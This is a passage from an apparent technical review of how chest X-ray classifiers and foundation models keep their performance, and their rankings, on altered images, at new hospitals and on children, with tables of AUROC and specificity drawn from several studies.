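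Training on images with altered gamma, contrast and brightness made DenseNet more robust too, although ViT still seemed more robust overall. Using both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR is a better test than using one dataset, but still a fairly easy one, because both come from US hospitals and the same 14-category program labeled them.

### Other benchmarks of altered images

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, found that a transformer lost much less accuracy than a convolutional network on altered images. Averaged over 12 medical datasets, balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common classes equal weight, fell from 78.9% to 72.0% for ViT-B/16 and from 79.8% to 59.4% for DenseNet-121. Only two of the 12 datasets contain chest X-rays, and the models could rank differently on either of them.

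The convolutional networks also differed from one another. VGG16, an older design, scored 65.9% on the altered images and ResNet50 scored 56.2%, a larger gap than the one between VGG16 and the transformer.

Transformers also differ from one another. The four encoders that Mansur and colleagues tested on ChestX-ray14 are all vision transformers. I-JEPA, which ranked first after the brightness change, had the lowest AUROC of the four under strong random noise, at 0.54, while RadJEPA had the highest, at 0.64. The order of these two models therefore reversed even though the dataset and type of architecture stayed the same.

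*On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) compares five models trained on images paired with text. It applies seven kinds of change to the images in two chest X-ray benchmarks. Each model's score is its error on the altered images relative to that of CLIP, a general-purpose model whose score is 100 by definition.

| Model | MediMeta-C | MedMNIST-C |
| --- | --- | --- |
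| RobustMedCLIP | 78.0 | 61.0 |
| MedCLIP | 97.3 | 89.7 |
| UniMedCLIP | 97.5 | 107.0 |
| BioMedCLIP | 98.4 | 114.7 |
| CLIP | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Lower values are better. The first two models keep their places, while CLIP moves from last to third, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.7. But both benchmarks have 624 test images for the same pneumonia task, so they appear to be two versions of one collection, and this is probably not a comparison of two hospitals. RobustMedCLIP also had an advantage, because Imam and colleagues had tuned it on some of the unaltered training images.

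Muthyala and colleagues used three datasets from different sources: ChestX-ray14, MIMIC-CXR and a private dataset from Emory University. They blurred one small patch in half of the images, then trained a simple classifier to identify the blurred images using a foundation model's embedding, the list of numbers it produces for each image. With a vertical blur on a patch of 64 × 64 pixels (0.39% of the image), the classifier's AUROC was 0.69 to 0.77 for DINOv3 and MedSigLIP, 0.60 to 0.62 for DINOv2, and 0.52 to 0.55 for RAD-DINO and BiomedCLIP. These three groups ranked in the same order on all three datasets.

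The order is stable, but it does not rank the models by robustness in the usual sense. A model whose embedding barely changes when a patch is blurred may keep the same diagnosis, but it may also miss a small nodule. Muthyala and colleagues also tested a convolutional ResNet-50, which scored 0.600 on the Emory images, about the same as the transformer DINOv2.

### Unaltered images from new hospitals

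Chan suggests that transformers may be more durable in real-world use, but more than image quality changes at a new hospital. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, by Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, compares seven networks across four datasets, but all seven are convolutional.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained DenseNet-121 and the transformer ViT-B/16 on ChestX-ray14. They tested both networks on held-out ChestX-ray14 images and on two external sets labelled by radiologists, with 720 images from CheXpert and 3,000 from VinDr-CXR. The table gives the mean AUROC, with 95% confidence intervals for the external tests.

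| Test images | Findings | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChestX-ray14 | 8 shared with CheXpert | 0.857 | 0.844 |
| CheXpert | Same 8 | 0.824 (0.794–0.853) | 0.803 (0.766–0.838) |
| ChestX-ray14 | 10 tested on VinDr-CXR | 0.829 | 0.817 |
| VinDr-CXR | Same 10 | 0.893 (0.881–0.905) | 0.886 (0.874–0.895) |

DenseNet scored higher on all three datasets. But the intervals overlap at both external sites, and Chapagai and colleagues tested only one trained network of each type, so DenseNet's lead could be due to chance. Neither network had the better performance gap at both external sites. DenseNet lost less on CheXpert (0.033 against 0.041), but ViT gained slightly more on VinDr-CXR (0.069 against 0.064). Chapagai and colleagues think both networks scored higher on VinDr-CXR because its labels are cleaner.

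This test measures a different kind of robustness from Chan's, so it doesn't refute the finding that DeiT-B handled altered ChestX-ray14 images better than DenseNet-121 did. But it also doesn't support the idea that this advantage carries over to a new hospital.

Chapagai and colleagues also varied the brightness and contrast of their training images by up to 15% and rotated them by up to 14.4 degrees. In Islam and colleagues' tests, this kind of training helped DenseNet in particular, so it may have reduced any advantage the transformer had.

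For both networks, thresholds carried over to CheXpert much less well than AUROC did. Chapagai and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best F1 score on ChestX-ray14 validation images, then kept it fixed. On CheXpert, DenseNet's sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lung tissue) fell from 0.424 to 0.008, or about one of the 121 cases, and ViT found none. The AUROCs for edema were still 0.83 for DenseNet and 0.76 for ViT, so both networks usually scored patients with edema higher than patients without it, but nearly always below the threshold.

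Edema was also more common in the CheXpert images (17%) than in the ChestX-ray14 test set (2%). This difference alone cannot explain the missed cases, because sensitivity does not depend on prevalence. Patients with edema must have received lower scores, relative to the threshold, at the new hospital.

The thresholds failed in different directions. DenseNet's sensitivity for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) fell from 0.409 to 0.136 on CheXpert, but ViT's sensitivity for atelectasis rose from 0.495 to 0.700. A hospital using either network with its original thresholds would get a different mix of errors from the one its developers measured. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting the thresholds on a local sample before use.

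### Altered images in the CXR-LT 2026 competition

*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which teams trained models on PadChest to recognise 30 findings. The organisers tested the models on 1,400 other PadChest images, whose labels radiologists had reviewed. They then made one altered copy of each test image by enlarging or shrinking it by 10% and shifting it by 10% along each axis, and added random noise to about half of the copies.

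The main score was mean average precision (mAP). For each finding, average precision summarises how many of the model's highest-scoring images show it, and mAP is the mean over all findings. The last column of the table gives the scores on a separate subset of 300 unaltered images.

| Team | Network | Original images | Altered images | Drop | Subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | ConvNeXtV2, convolutional | 0.585 | 0.529 | 0.056 | 0.591 |
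| B | ConvNeXtV2 and SwinV2, mixed | 0.483 | 0.443 | 0.040 | 0.551 |
| C | ConvNeXt, convolutional | 0.460 | 0.433 | 0.027 | 0.652 |
| D | Swin-L, transformer | 0.430 | 0.393 | 0.037 | 0.375 |
| E | ConvNeXt-Large, convolutional | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.093 | 0.455 |
| F | DenseNet-121, convolutional | 0.236 | 0.188 | 0.048 | 0.322 |

The six teams in the table finished in the same order on the original and altered images. But if robustness means the smallest drop in performance, team C ranks first and team A, the winner, ranks fifth. Convolutional networks took first and last place, and the one pure transformer took fourth. The teams used different pretraining data, image sizes and training methods, so these results cannot isolate the effect of architecture.

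Dong and colleagues describe the ranking as generally stable on held-out subsets, but their figures for the 30 findings only partly support this. On the 300-image subset, team C overtakes both A and B, which changes the winner, and E overtakes D. The Spearman correlation with the main ranking is 0.77. The confidence intervals of A and C overlap, so the change in their order could be noise.

Rare findings probably make the ranking less stable. Teams A and B scored almost the same on common findings (0.734 and 0.736), but on findings present in fewer than 0.1% of cases, A scored 0.826 and B scored 0.328. A's overall lead therefore depends on a few images, and a small subset may contain none of them.

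Another problem is that Dong and colleagues drew the subset from the training data. If the teams trained on those images, a high score may partly reflect memorization.

Even a clean subset would provide little evidence about performance at a new hospital. A random sample of PadChest images comes from the same scanners and mix of patients as the rest, so its scores differ from those on the full set only by chance. If a model relies on a text marker that the Spanish hospital uses, the marker will appear in every subset and the model will keep its rank. Drawing more subsets gives a more precise estimate of the ranking at that one hospital.

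The organisers did include a small external test on six rare findings for which the teams had no training labels. Dong and colleagues give results for three leading teams, which finished in the same order on 305 PadChest images and 79 ChestX-ray14 images. With only three teams, two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. The 79 images were also an unusual selection, because every one showed at least one of the six findings, but only three showed infarction and one showed osteopenia (low bone density). Dong and colleagues call this comparison exploratory.

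## Seven networks moved between four hospital datasets

Rafferty and Rajan trained each of seven convolutional networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest in turn, then tested every trained network on all four, which gave 28 internal and 84 external scores. Here, a network is robust if it keeps a high AUROC at a new hospital. In one case, the ranking of the seven networks almost completely reversed at the new hospital, but most of them had stopped working there. Other studies of the same datasets found much smaller drops in performance.

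### The training and test images

Rafferty and Rajan kept only posterior–anterior (PA) X-rays, for which the patient usually stands and the beam enters through the back. Staff often use the other frontal view, anterior–posterior (AP), for patients too ill to stand. Keeping only PA images removes a technical difference between hospitals, but it also removes many of the sickest patients. CheXpert loses the most, since 85% of its frontal images are AP, according to *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025).

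Rafferty and Rajan then applied one-sided selection, an undersampling method that drops images of common classes if they are redundant or lie very close to images of a rarer class. This left between 14,180 images (in CheXpert) and 35,892 (in MIMIC-CXR) per dataset. They split each dataset into training, validation and test images after this step, so the test sets also lack those borderline images, and the scores are probably higher than they would be for unselected patients.

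The six shared labels are no finding, pneumonia, pneumothorax, cardiomegaly, lung cancer and pleural effusion. PadChest has only 48 pneumothorax images after these steps, which leaves about five for the test set. Those five images determine a sixth of every macro-averaged PadChest score.

Rafferty and Rajan write that they kept every finding when an image showed several, but each image seems to have had only one label. In three of the four datasets, the counts for the six labels add up to the total. The F1 scores also fit this. A network that flags every patient for all six labels has a sensitivity of 1. If one label in six is correct, its precision is 1/6 and its F1 is 2 × (1/6) / (1 + 1/6) = 2/7, or 0.286. ResNet50, trained on ChestX-ray14 and tested on MIMIC-CXR, flagged almost everyone and scored 0.286. With one label per image, a patient with both pneumonia and an effusion would count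 as negative for one of them or drop out of the data.

All seven networks had the same training settings. Rafferty and Rajan report one score for each combination, with no repeat training runs and no confidence intervals.

### First on MIMIC-CXR, last on ChestX-ray14

The strongest reversal is among the networks trained on MIMIC-CXR. The table gives their AUROCs, with ranks in brackets.

| Network | MIMIC-CXR (internal) | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest | CheXpert |
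| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.893 (1) | 0.475 (7) | 0.725 (3) | 0.510 (4) |
| DenseNet161 | 0.879 (2) | 0.478 (6) | 0.490 (6) | 0.501 (6) |
| ResNeXt101 | 0.875 (3) | 0.487 (5) | 0.485 (7) | 0.508 (5) |
| ResNet50 | 0.873 (4) | 0.505 (3) | 0.841 (2) | 0.516 (3) |
| ResNet101 | 0.872 (5) | 0.499 (4) | 0.860 (1) | 0.498 (7) |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.853 (6) | 0.708 (2) | 0.556 (5) | 0.551 (2) |
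| ConvNeXt-B | 0.760 (7) | 0.741 (1) | 0.700 (4) | 0.582 (1) |

EfficientNetV2-S is first on MIMIC-CXR and last on ChestX-ray14, and ConvNeXt-B is the other way round. The squared rank differences between those two columns add up to 110, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6 × 110/336 = −0.96. Only 7 of the 5,040 possible orders of seven networks are at least this close to a full reversal.

The model rankings on ChestX-ray14 and PadChest are only weakly correlated (Spearman 0.14). The two ResNets lead on PadChest and ConvNeXt-S is fifth, but a researcher who used ChestX-ray14 as the only external test would conclude that the ConvNeXt design is the robust one.

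The same calculation for all twelve pairs of datasets shows how well the internal order predicts the external one:

| Source dataset | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheXpert | – | −0.93 | −0.61 | −0.21 |
| MIMIC-CXR | −0.54 | – | −0.96 | −0.18 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.41 | 0.59 | – | −0.09 |
| PadChest | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.13 | – |

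Two unrelated rankings of seven networks give a coefficient beyond ±0.79 about 5% of the time. Only three of the twelve coefficients are that extreme, two showing reversal and one showing agreement, so the networks that do best internally don't reliably do worst elsewhere. That pattern appeared with CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR as the source, mostly because of the two ConvNeXt networks, which rank in the bottom two on all four internal tests.

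### The order of failed networks

Five of the seven MIMIC-trained networks score between 0.475 and 0.505 on ChestX-ray14, no better than guessing. The test set has about 3,100 images, including about 60 with pneumonia and 70 with cardiomegaly, so the six-label mean of a network at chance level has a standard error of roughly 0.01. The order of these five is therefore mostly luck, but it counts fully towards the −0.96.

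The ConvNeXt networks lead by more than 0.2, which is far too much for sampling error to explain. The ranking shows that two networks still partly worked after the move and five did not, so it does not compare the robustness of seven working networks.

Failures like this are common in the study, where 31 of the 84 external AUROCs are below 0.55. All seven networks trained on ChestX-ray14 score between 0.484 and 0.538 on CheXpert, which is close to chance, so ResNet50's first place there means little.

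By contrast, all seven networks trained on PadChest work on ChestX-ray14, with AUROCs from 0.806 to 0.830, and six of them are within 0.011 of each other. Their order also means little, because the differences are about the size of the sampling error.

The seven networks differ much more clearly at fixed thresholds than in AUROC. EfficientNetV2-S and ConvNeXt-B have almost the same AUROC on ChestX-ray14, 0.807 and 0.808. With the thresholds that Rafferty and Rajan chose on PadChest, EfficientNetV2-S has a specificity of 0.371 and ConvNeXt-B has 0.003. ConvNeXt-B ranks the patients just as well but flags nearly all of them for every finding. Both networks would need new thresholds to be usable at the new hospital.

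ResNet50 and ResNet101 are shallower and deeper versions of the same design, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how unstable the external scores are. Their internal AUROCs never differ by more than 0.012, but when trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, ResNet50 scores 0.590 and ResNet101 scores 0.880. Depth might matter that much for this pair of datasets, but retraining the same network might also have changed the score by that much.

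### Smaller losses in earlier studies

Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, had already moved networks between the same four datasets. They trained one DenseNet-121 on each and reported the mean AUROC over eight labels, five of which are also among Rafferty and Rajan's six. On CheXpert, their MIMIC-trained network scored 0.763 and their CheXpert-trained network scored 0.804, so training on the other hospital's data lowered the score by about 0.04. The performance gap between the MIMIC-trained network's own test set, where it scored 0.828, and CheXpert is slightly larger, at 0.07.

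DenseNet161, Rafferty and Rajan's closest equivalent to Pooch and colleagues' network, fell from 0.879 on MIMIC-CXR to 0.501 on CheXpert. The choice of labels does not explain the difference between the two studies, because Pooch and colleagues' network averages 0.79 on CheXpert across the five shared labels.

| Source → target | Rafferty and Rajan, mean of seven | Rafferty and Rajan, range | Pooch and colleagues |
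| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-CXR → CheXpert | 0.524 | 0.498–0.582 | 0.763 |
| MIMIC-CXR → ChestX-ray14 | 0.556 | 0.475–0.741 | 0.801 |
| MIMIC-CXR → PadChest | 0.665 | 0.485–0.860 | 0.823 |
| CheXpert → MIMIC-CXR | 0.627 | 0.561–0.696 | 0.786 |
| CheXpert → ChestX-ray14 | 0.547 | 0.475–0.613 | 0.793 |
| CheXpert → PadChest | 0.696 | 0.543–0.880 | 0.816 |
| ChestX-ray14 → CheXpert | 0.512 | 0.484–0.538 | 0.682 |
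| ChestX-ray14 → MIMIC-CXR | 0.616 | 0.506–0.685 | 0.741 |
| ChestX-ray14 → PadChest | 0.821 | 0.723–0.895 | 0.793 |
| PadChest → CheXpert | 0.588 | 0.533–0.646 | 0.676 |
| PadChest → MIMIC-CXR | 0.549 | 0.480–0.681 | 0.714 |
| PadChest → ChestX-ray14 | 0.813 | 0.806–0.830 | 0.729 |

The single DenseNet-121 beats the best of the seven later networks on eight of the twelve pairs. All seven later networks beat it on the other four, which are the three tests on PadChest and the move from PadChest to ChestX-ray14.

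The two studies also support different choices of training data. Pooch and colleagues recommend CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and found PadChest to be the worst source for every target. In the later study, networks trained on PadChest have a higher average on both ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert than networks trained on any other external source.

In *CheXternal*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021) also found that models could maintain their performance on a new dataset. They ran eight models that different teams had submitted to a public CheXpert competition, without changing them, on 420 ChestX-ray14 images labeled by radiologists. They scored five findings with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well yes-or-no predictions agree with the true labels. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The models averaged 0.570 on CheXpert and 0.578 on the ChestX-ray14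 images.

The average combines increases and decreases on individual findings. From CheXpert to the NIH images, the score for cardiomegaly fell from 0.643 to 0.517, and the score for consolidation rose from 0.336 to 0.551. Radiologists who read the same images also did worse on cardiomegaly and better on consolidation on the NIH images, so some of the change reflects how hard the cases were. On average the models beat the radiologists by 0.002 on CheXpert and by 0.041 on the NIH images, where none of the eight was significantly worse than the radiologists.

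All seven CheXpert-trained networks in Rafferty and Rajan's study were moved the same way and scored between 0.475 and 0.613 in AUROC. *CheXternal* shows that AUROC need not fall this far, but it is not a matched comparison. Its competition models were probably stronger than average to begin with, and the two studies have only two findings in common, cardiomegaly and effusion. Rajpurkar and colleagues also report averages over the eight models without saying which came first at each hospital, so their results cannot show whether the ranking stayed the same.

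Newer work by Zhang and colleagues supports this. Their ResNet-50, trained on CheXpert, scored 0.836 for pneumothorax and 0.855 for effusion on MIMIC-CXR. Rafferty and Rajan's ResNet50 averaged 0.563 over six labels with the same training and test datasets. If it had matched Zhang's scores on those two labels, its other four would have averaged 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

Zhang and colleagues report that the best model changed between datasets, but this is much less certain than their finding that the models still worked when moved between datasets. For pneumothorax, DenseNet-121 led ResNet-50 by 0.935 to 0.914 on CheXpert, while ResNet-50 led by 0.836 to 0.810 on MIMIC-CXR. The CheXpert test had only 202 images, and the confidence intervals overlap on both datasets. For effusion, ResNet-50 was slightly ahead on both.

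### Possible explanations for the conflict

Rafferty and Rajan's study differs from the earlier ones in several ways, and they did not vary these one at a time. Some explanations cannot be the whole cause.

In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) trained a DenseNet-121 on about 67,000 PA images from MIMIC-CXR and tested it on PA images from other hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.772 on MIMIC-CXR, 0.700 on CheXpert, 0.661 on ChestX-ray14 and 0.721 on PadChest. These drops are mostly larger than those found by Pooch and colleagues, who used both frontal views, but the network stayed well above chance.

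The amount of training data may have contributed. Pooch and colleagues trained on about 175,000 MIMIC-CXR images, six times as many as Rafferty and Rajan. But Rafferty and Rajan's PadChest networks trained on fewer than 17,000 images and still scored above 0.80 on ChestX-ray14, so a small training set alone does not cause scores to collapse.

Patient age affects performance within one hospital, but it does not seem to be the main cause of the losses between hospitals. When Rafferty and Rajan divided the ChestX-ray14 test patients by age, DenseNet161 had an AUROC of 0.938 for those aged 40 to 64 and 0.612 for older patients, a difference as large as many of the losses between hospitals. Patients over 65 account for 12% of the ChestX-ray14 images and 63% of the PadChest images, so if age were the main cause, networks should do badly when they move from ChestX-ray14 to PadChest. Instead, that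 pair has the highest average.

In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) favour differences in labelling as the explanation for failed transfers in general. They trained three DenseNets on each dataset and averaged their outputs. Predictions for cardiomegaly, edema and effusion transferred well, while those for pneumonia and some other findings did not. They argue that a change in the images would have harmed predictions for every finding, so the hospitals must mean different things by the same label. The argument has a gap, because a change in image quality could hide a small lesion and leave an enlarged heart easy to see.

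Labelling is a poor explanation for the near-chance scores. The same program labelled both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, yet all seven MIMIC-trained networks failed on CheXpert. With an average of 0.50, cardiomegaly and effusion could also have transferred well only if other findings scored below chance.

That leaves differences in the images and in how the researchers prepared them. Rafferty and Rajan trained another DenseNet-161 to predict which of the four datasets an X-ray came from, and its accuracy showed that the images differ. It correctly classified at least 99.9% of the images from MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, and 89.7% of those from CheXpert. Guessing would give 25%. All the images were PA, so the model could not have used the view to tell the datasets apart.

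This shows that each dataset has a recognisable signature, but not that the diagnostic networks relied on it. A signature could help a network tell sick patients from healthy ones only if it varied with disease within the hospital that supplied the training images, for instance because sicker patients went to a different scanner. A network can also fail on unfamiliar images without having learned to use a signature.

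Preparation is harder to judge. Pooch and colleagues and Moroianu and colleagues both started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. Rafferty and Rajan do not say whether they did, what image size they used, or how they treated uncertain labels. Missing pretraining or a processing fault, such as pixel values on a different scale in one dataset, could push scores to chance, but the published results do not establish either. A simple mix-up in the order of the labels is less likely, because it would harm all seven networks alike, and the MIMIC-trained ResNets scored 0.84 and 0.86 on PadChest while DenseNet161 scored 0.49.

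### Two radiologists check the labels

Rafferty and Rajan also asked two radiologists to check a sample of labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Each looked at 120 images per dataset, 20 for each of the six labels, and said whether they agreed with the label. The table shows how many of each 20 labels each radiologist accepted.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR, first reader | MIMIC-CXR, second reader | CheXpert, first reader | CheXpert, second reader |
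| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No finding | 17 | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| Cardiomegaly | 16 | 19 | 10 | 13 |
| Pleural effusion | 11 | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Pneumonia | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Pneumothorax | 6 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Lung cancer | 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Across all six labels, the two radiologists accepted 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels, and 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. At least one radiologist rejected the label of 71 MIMIC-CXR images and 70 CheXpert images, and the original report supported the rejection in 61 and 64 of these cases, respectively. Most of the errors therefore arose when the program turned the report into labels. In one example, a doctor had ordered the X-ray to check for pneumonia and the report described no sign of it, but the program still recorded pneumonia.

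The overall figures make the labels look worse than they are for a typical image, because the sample contains as many lung cancers as normal X-rays. Weighting the MIMIC-CXR results by how common each label is in the study's data raises agreement to about 69% for the first radiologist and 73% for the second. Each figure is also imprecise because there are only 20 images per label. The radiologists disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images, so some findings are hard to determine from one frontal view.

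Errors on this scale matter most when networks have similar internal scores. Five of the MIMIC-trained networks are within 0.021 of each other on MIMIC-CXR. Where a radiologist rejects more than half of the pneumonia labels, a network with such a small lead may be ahead because it best predicts the labelling program's mistakes.

### Dataset pair or architecture?

Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the loss of performance depends more on the pair of datasets than on the architecture. Their scores support this on average. The pair of datasets accounts for 63% of the variance in the 84 external AUROCs, and the architecture accounts for 5%. Average external AUROC runs from 0.570 for ResNeXt101 to 0.656 for ResNet101, a much narrower range than the 0.512 to 0.821 between the worst and best pairs. DenseNet161 ranks first on three of the four internal tests but sixth of seven by average external AUROC.

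The other 32% of the variance is a mixture of chance and of architectures doing well on some dataset pairs and badly on others. Only repeat training runs could separate the two. If much of it is not chance, architecture matters a good deal once the pair is fixed, as it is for any hospital about to install a model. The MIMIC-trained networks score from 0.485 to 0.860 on PadChest, so choosing the wrong one would have given a hospital a useless model instead of a good one.

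The 5% also applies only to seven convolutional networks trained with identical settings, which may not have suited all of them. Rafferty and Rajan's ConvNeXt-B scored 0.760 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.751 on CheXpert. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues got 0.827 and 0.825 from the same architecture with newer pretraining and larger images, although they used a different list of ten labels. ConvNeXt-B's last place on MIMIC-CXR, one half of the striking reversal, may therefore be due more to its training than to its design.

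The effect of the dataset pair also carries over only partly from one study to another. Rafferty and Rajan's averages and the scores of Pooch and colleagues rank the twelve pairs differently, with a Spearman correlation of only 0.36. In both studies, however, PadChest is the easiest target for networks trained on each of the other three datasets, and CheXpert is the hardest for networks trained on MIMIC-CXR or ChestX-ray14.

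## Foundation models tested in other countries and on children

Rafferty and Rajan trained each of their networks on a single hospital's X-rays. Developers pretrain foundation models on much larger collections, so their rankings might depend less on the test data. One benchmark tests this by running ten published models on X-rays from six countries, and another by training models on adults' X-rays and testing them on children's. In both, two models stay near the top almost everywhere, but the order below them changes. A different model ranks first if robustness is defined as the smallest performance gap.

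### Ten models in six countries

In *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well published models maintain their performance at new hospitals. The first version, from May 2025, covered eight models, six public datasets from four countries and three private Chinese datasets. The 2026 revision covers ten models and 466,135 X-rays from 12 datasets. Seven are public, and the other five come from hospitals in China, Japan and Germany whose images no developer could have trained on.

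Three of the models are convolutional networks trained on labelled images. DenseNet and ResNet come from TorchXRayVision, the library that also provided the models Ghamizi and colleagues attacked, and X-Raydar comes from a project at six UK hospitals.

Five others are vision-language models, most trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. To test whether a model can detect a finding, researchers write a description of the finding and measure how closely the image matches it. This is called zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples. Two of the models, MedKLIP and MAVL, also use structured medical knowledge. MedKLIP's developers reduced each report to a list of findings, with the position of each and whether it was present. MAVL's developers had a language model describe what each disease looks like.

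The last two are versions of CheXagent. The original generates text answers to questions but no score for ranking patients, so Xu and colleagues left it out of the main comparison. They built the other version by training classifiers on the output of CheXagent's image encoder.

In the first version of the study, MAVL and MedKLIP ranked first and second by AUROC on both the public and the private datasets, but DenseNet and ResNet swapped places. On findings that all the models could score, DenseNet had an AUROC of 0.81 to ResNet's 0.78 on public data, and 0.84 to ResNet's 0.91 on private data.

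The revision ranks models by their specificity at 95% sensitivity. For each finding in each dataset, the researchers take the threshold at which a model flags 95% of the patients who have the finding, then calculate the share of the other patients it leaves unflagged. Random guessing would score 0.05, because it would also flag 95% of the patients without the finding. MAVL and MedKLIP have the highest score, 0.37, which means they flag almost two thirds of the patients who don't have the finding. Because the researchers choose a new threshold for each dataset, this score does not show whether a threshold chosen at one hospital would work at another.

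On the public datasets, the top three models are now MAVL, DenseNet and MedKLIP, with leading scores of 0.42 to 0.43. On the five hospital datasets, the order is MedKLIP, MAVL, ResNet and DenseNet, and MedKLIP scores about 0.33. DenseNet drops from second to fourth and again falls behind ResNet. The two versions share some of their data, so this repeated result is weaker confirmation than it looks.

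DenseNet's AUROC was higher on private data than on public data in the first version, but its specificity was 0.15 lower on the hospital datasets in the second. Xu and colleagues changed both the measure and the set of hospitals between versions, so it is hard to say which caused the difference.

Some places in the revised ranking are probably ties. The 95% confidence intervals for the two overall leaders run from about 0.30 to 0.44, far wider than the gaps between the top three models on public data. These intervals mostly reflect how much a model's score varies between findings. Every model scores lower on some findings than others, and often on the same ones, so comparing two models finding by finding might separate them better.

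### Public test sets that were also training sets

DenseNet may rank high on public data because its developers trained it on six public sources, and five of the seven public test sets come from those sources. (One source appears under two names, OpenI and IU-Xray.) PadChest and IU-Xray have no official test split, so DenseNet may have trained on some of the images that Xu and colleagues tested it on. MAVL and MedKLIP trained only on MIMIC-CXR, so six of the seven public datasets are external for them.

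DenseNet's drop of 0.15 therefore comes partly from moving from an internal to an external test, while MedKLIP's drop of 0.09 is closer to a comparison of two external tests.

The swap between DenseNet and ResNet could have the same cause. Xu and colleagues list the same six training sources for both networks, but the Hugging Face page for the library's ResNet lists a different set, without CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR. If that page is right, ResNet trained on three of the public test sets and DenseNet on five. DenseNet would then have an advantage on public data that it would lose at a hospital new to both.

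Training data may also explain the most visible reversal between countries. MAVL, MedKLIP and DenseNet take the top three places in four of the six countries. In Spain, however, ResNet comes first with a specificity of 0.48, and MAVL is fourth with 0.40. The only Spanish dataset is PadChest, which appears in both lists of ResNet's training data. Germany is the other exception, with DenseNet in fourth place. Overlap with training data cannot explain that result, because both German datasets were unavailable when the developers built the models.

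Spain, Vietnam and Japan each have only one dataset in the study, so their "country" rankings are really rankings on one dataset.

### Averages over datasets and findings

Xu and colleagues average each model's scores for a finding over the datasets that label it, then average over the findings. This stops a finding that appears in many datasets from dominating, but it can hide changes in the models' ranking between datasets. If model A scores 0.50 at one hospital and 0.30 at another, while model B scores 0.30 and 0.45, A has the higher average but B is the better choice for the second hospital. They have released a table of 36,885 rows with the scores for each model, dataset and finding, so others can look for such cases.

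The public and hospital datasets also label different findings. Across the nine models that give scores, the mean specificity is 0.34 for diffuse findings such as edema, which change a large part of the image, and 0.15 for focal ones such as nodules and fractures. Models will therefore score lower on a group of datasets with more focal findings, even if the hospitals are no different. When Xu and colleagues restricted the overall ranking to findings that all nine models could score, MAVL and MedKLIP still led.

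Missing labels are another problem. The researchers excluded unclear or missing labels separately for each finding, which is reasonable but can leave an unrepresentative group of patients. In Thorax XR, one of the German datasets, 82% of the remaining fracture labels are positive. Specificity is calculated only from the other 18%, and those patients are unlikely to be typical of people without a fracture.

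X-Raydar's last place is the least trustworthy part of the ranking. In the first version it had an AUROC of 0.36, so reversing its outputs would have given 0.64. A score well below 0.5 suggests that the outputs had the wrong sign or were matched to the wrong labels. In the revision, X-Raydar's specificity is 0.05 to 0.07 for focal, regional and diffuse findings, which is about what guessing would give.

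X-Raydar predicts its own set of 37 findings, which Xu and colleagues had to match to their list. Their appendix assigns outputs such as "bulla" and "cavity" to X-Raydar, DenseNet and ResNet, although the 18 outputs of DenseNet and ResNet, the two library networks, include neither finding. This could be only an error in the appendix, but the matching needs to be checked before anyone concludes that X-Raydar fails outside the UK.

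### From adults to children

Children's chests differ from adults' in anatomy and common diseases. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) trained eight models on adult X-rays from VinDr-CXR and tested them on held-out adults and children from another dataset, PediCXR. Robustness here means maintaining a high AUROC from adults to children.

Two of the models, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, are ordinary convolutional networks pretrained on everyday photographs. The other six are foundation models. CLIP and DINOv2 were also trained on general images, and BiomedCLIP was trained on figures and captions from biomedical papers. MedCLIP and BioViL-T were trained on medical images and text, and RAD-DINO on chest X-rays without text.

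Each model has an encoder f, which turns an image x into a list of numbers h = f(x). A final layer then computes a probability for each finding k,

p_k = σ(w_k · h + b_k)

where σ is the function that converts a raw score to a probability, and w_k and b_k are the weights for that finding. Inácio and colleagues compared three ways of training this system on the adult X-rays:

- **Linear probing** leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only the final layer. For RAD-DINO, this means about 3,800 weights out of 86.6 million.
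- **Partial fine-tuning** also trains the last block of the encoder.
- **Full fine-tuning** trains everything.

Linear probing shows how useful the pretrained features already are. Full fine-tuning can create better features for the task, but it can also overwrite features that would have worked on other patients. Partial fine-tuning differs between models, changing about 8% of RAD-DINO's weights and 57% of BioViL-T's.

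The table gives the mean AUROC on children over three training runs, in per cent. The performance gap, in brackets, is the AUROC on adults minus the AUROC on children.

| Model | Linear probing | Partial fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
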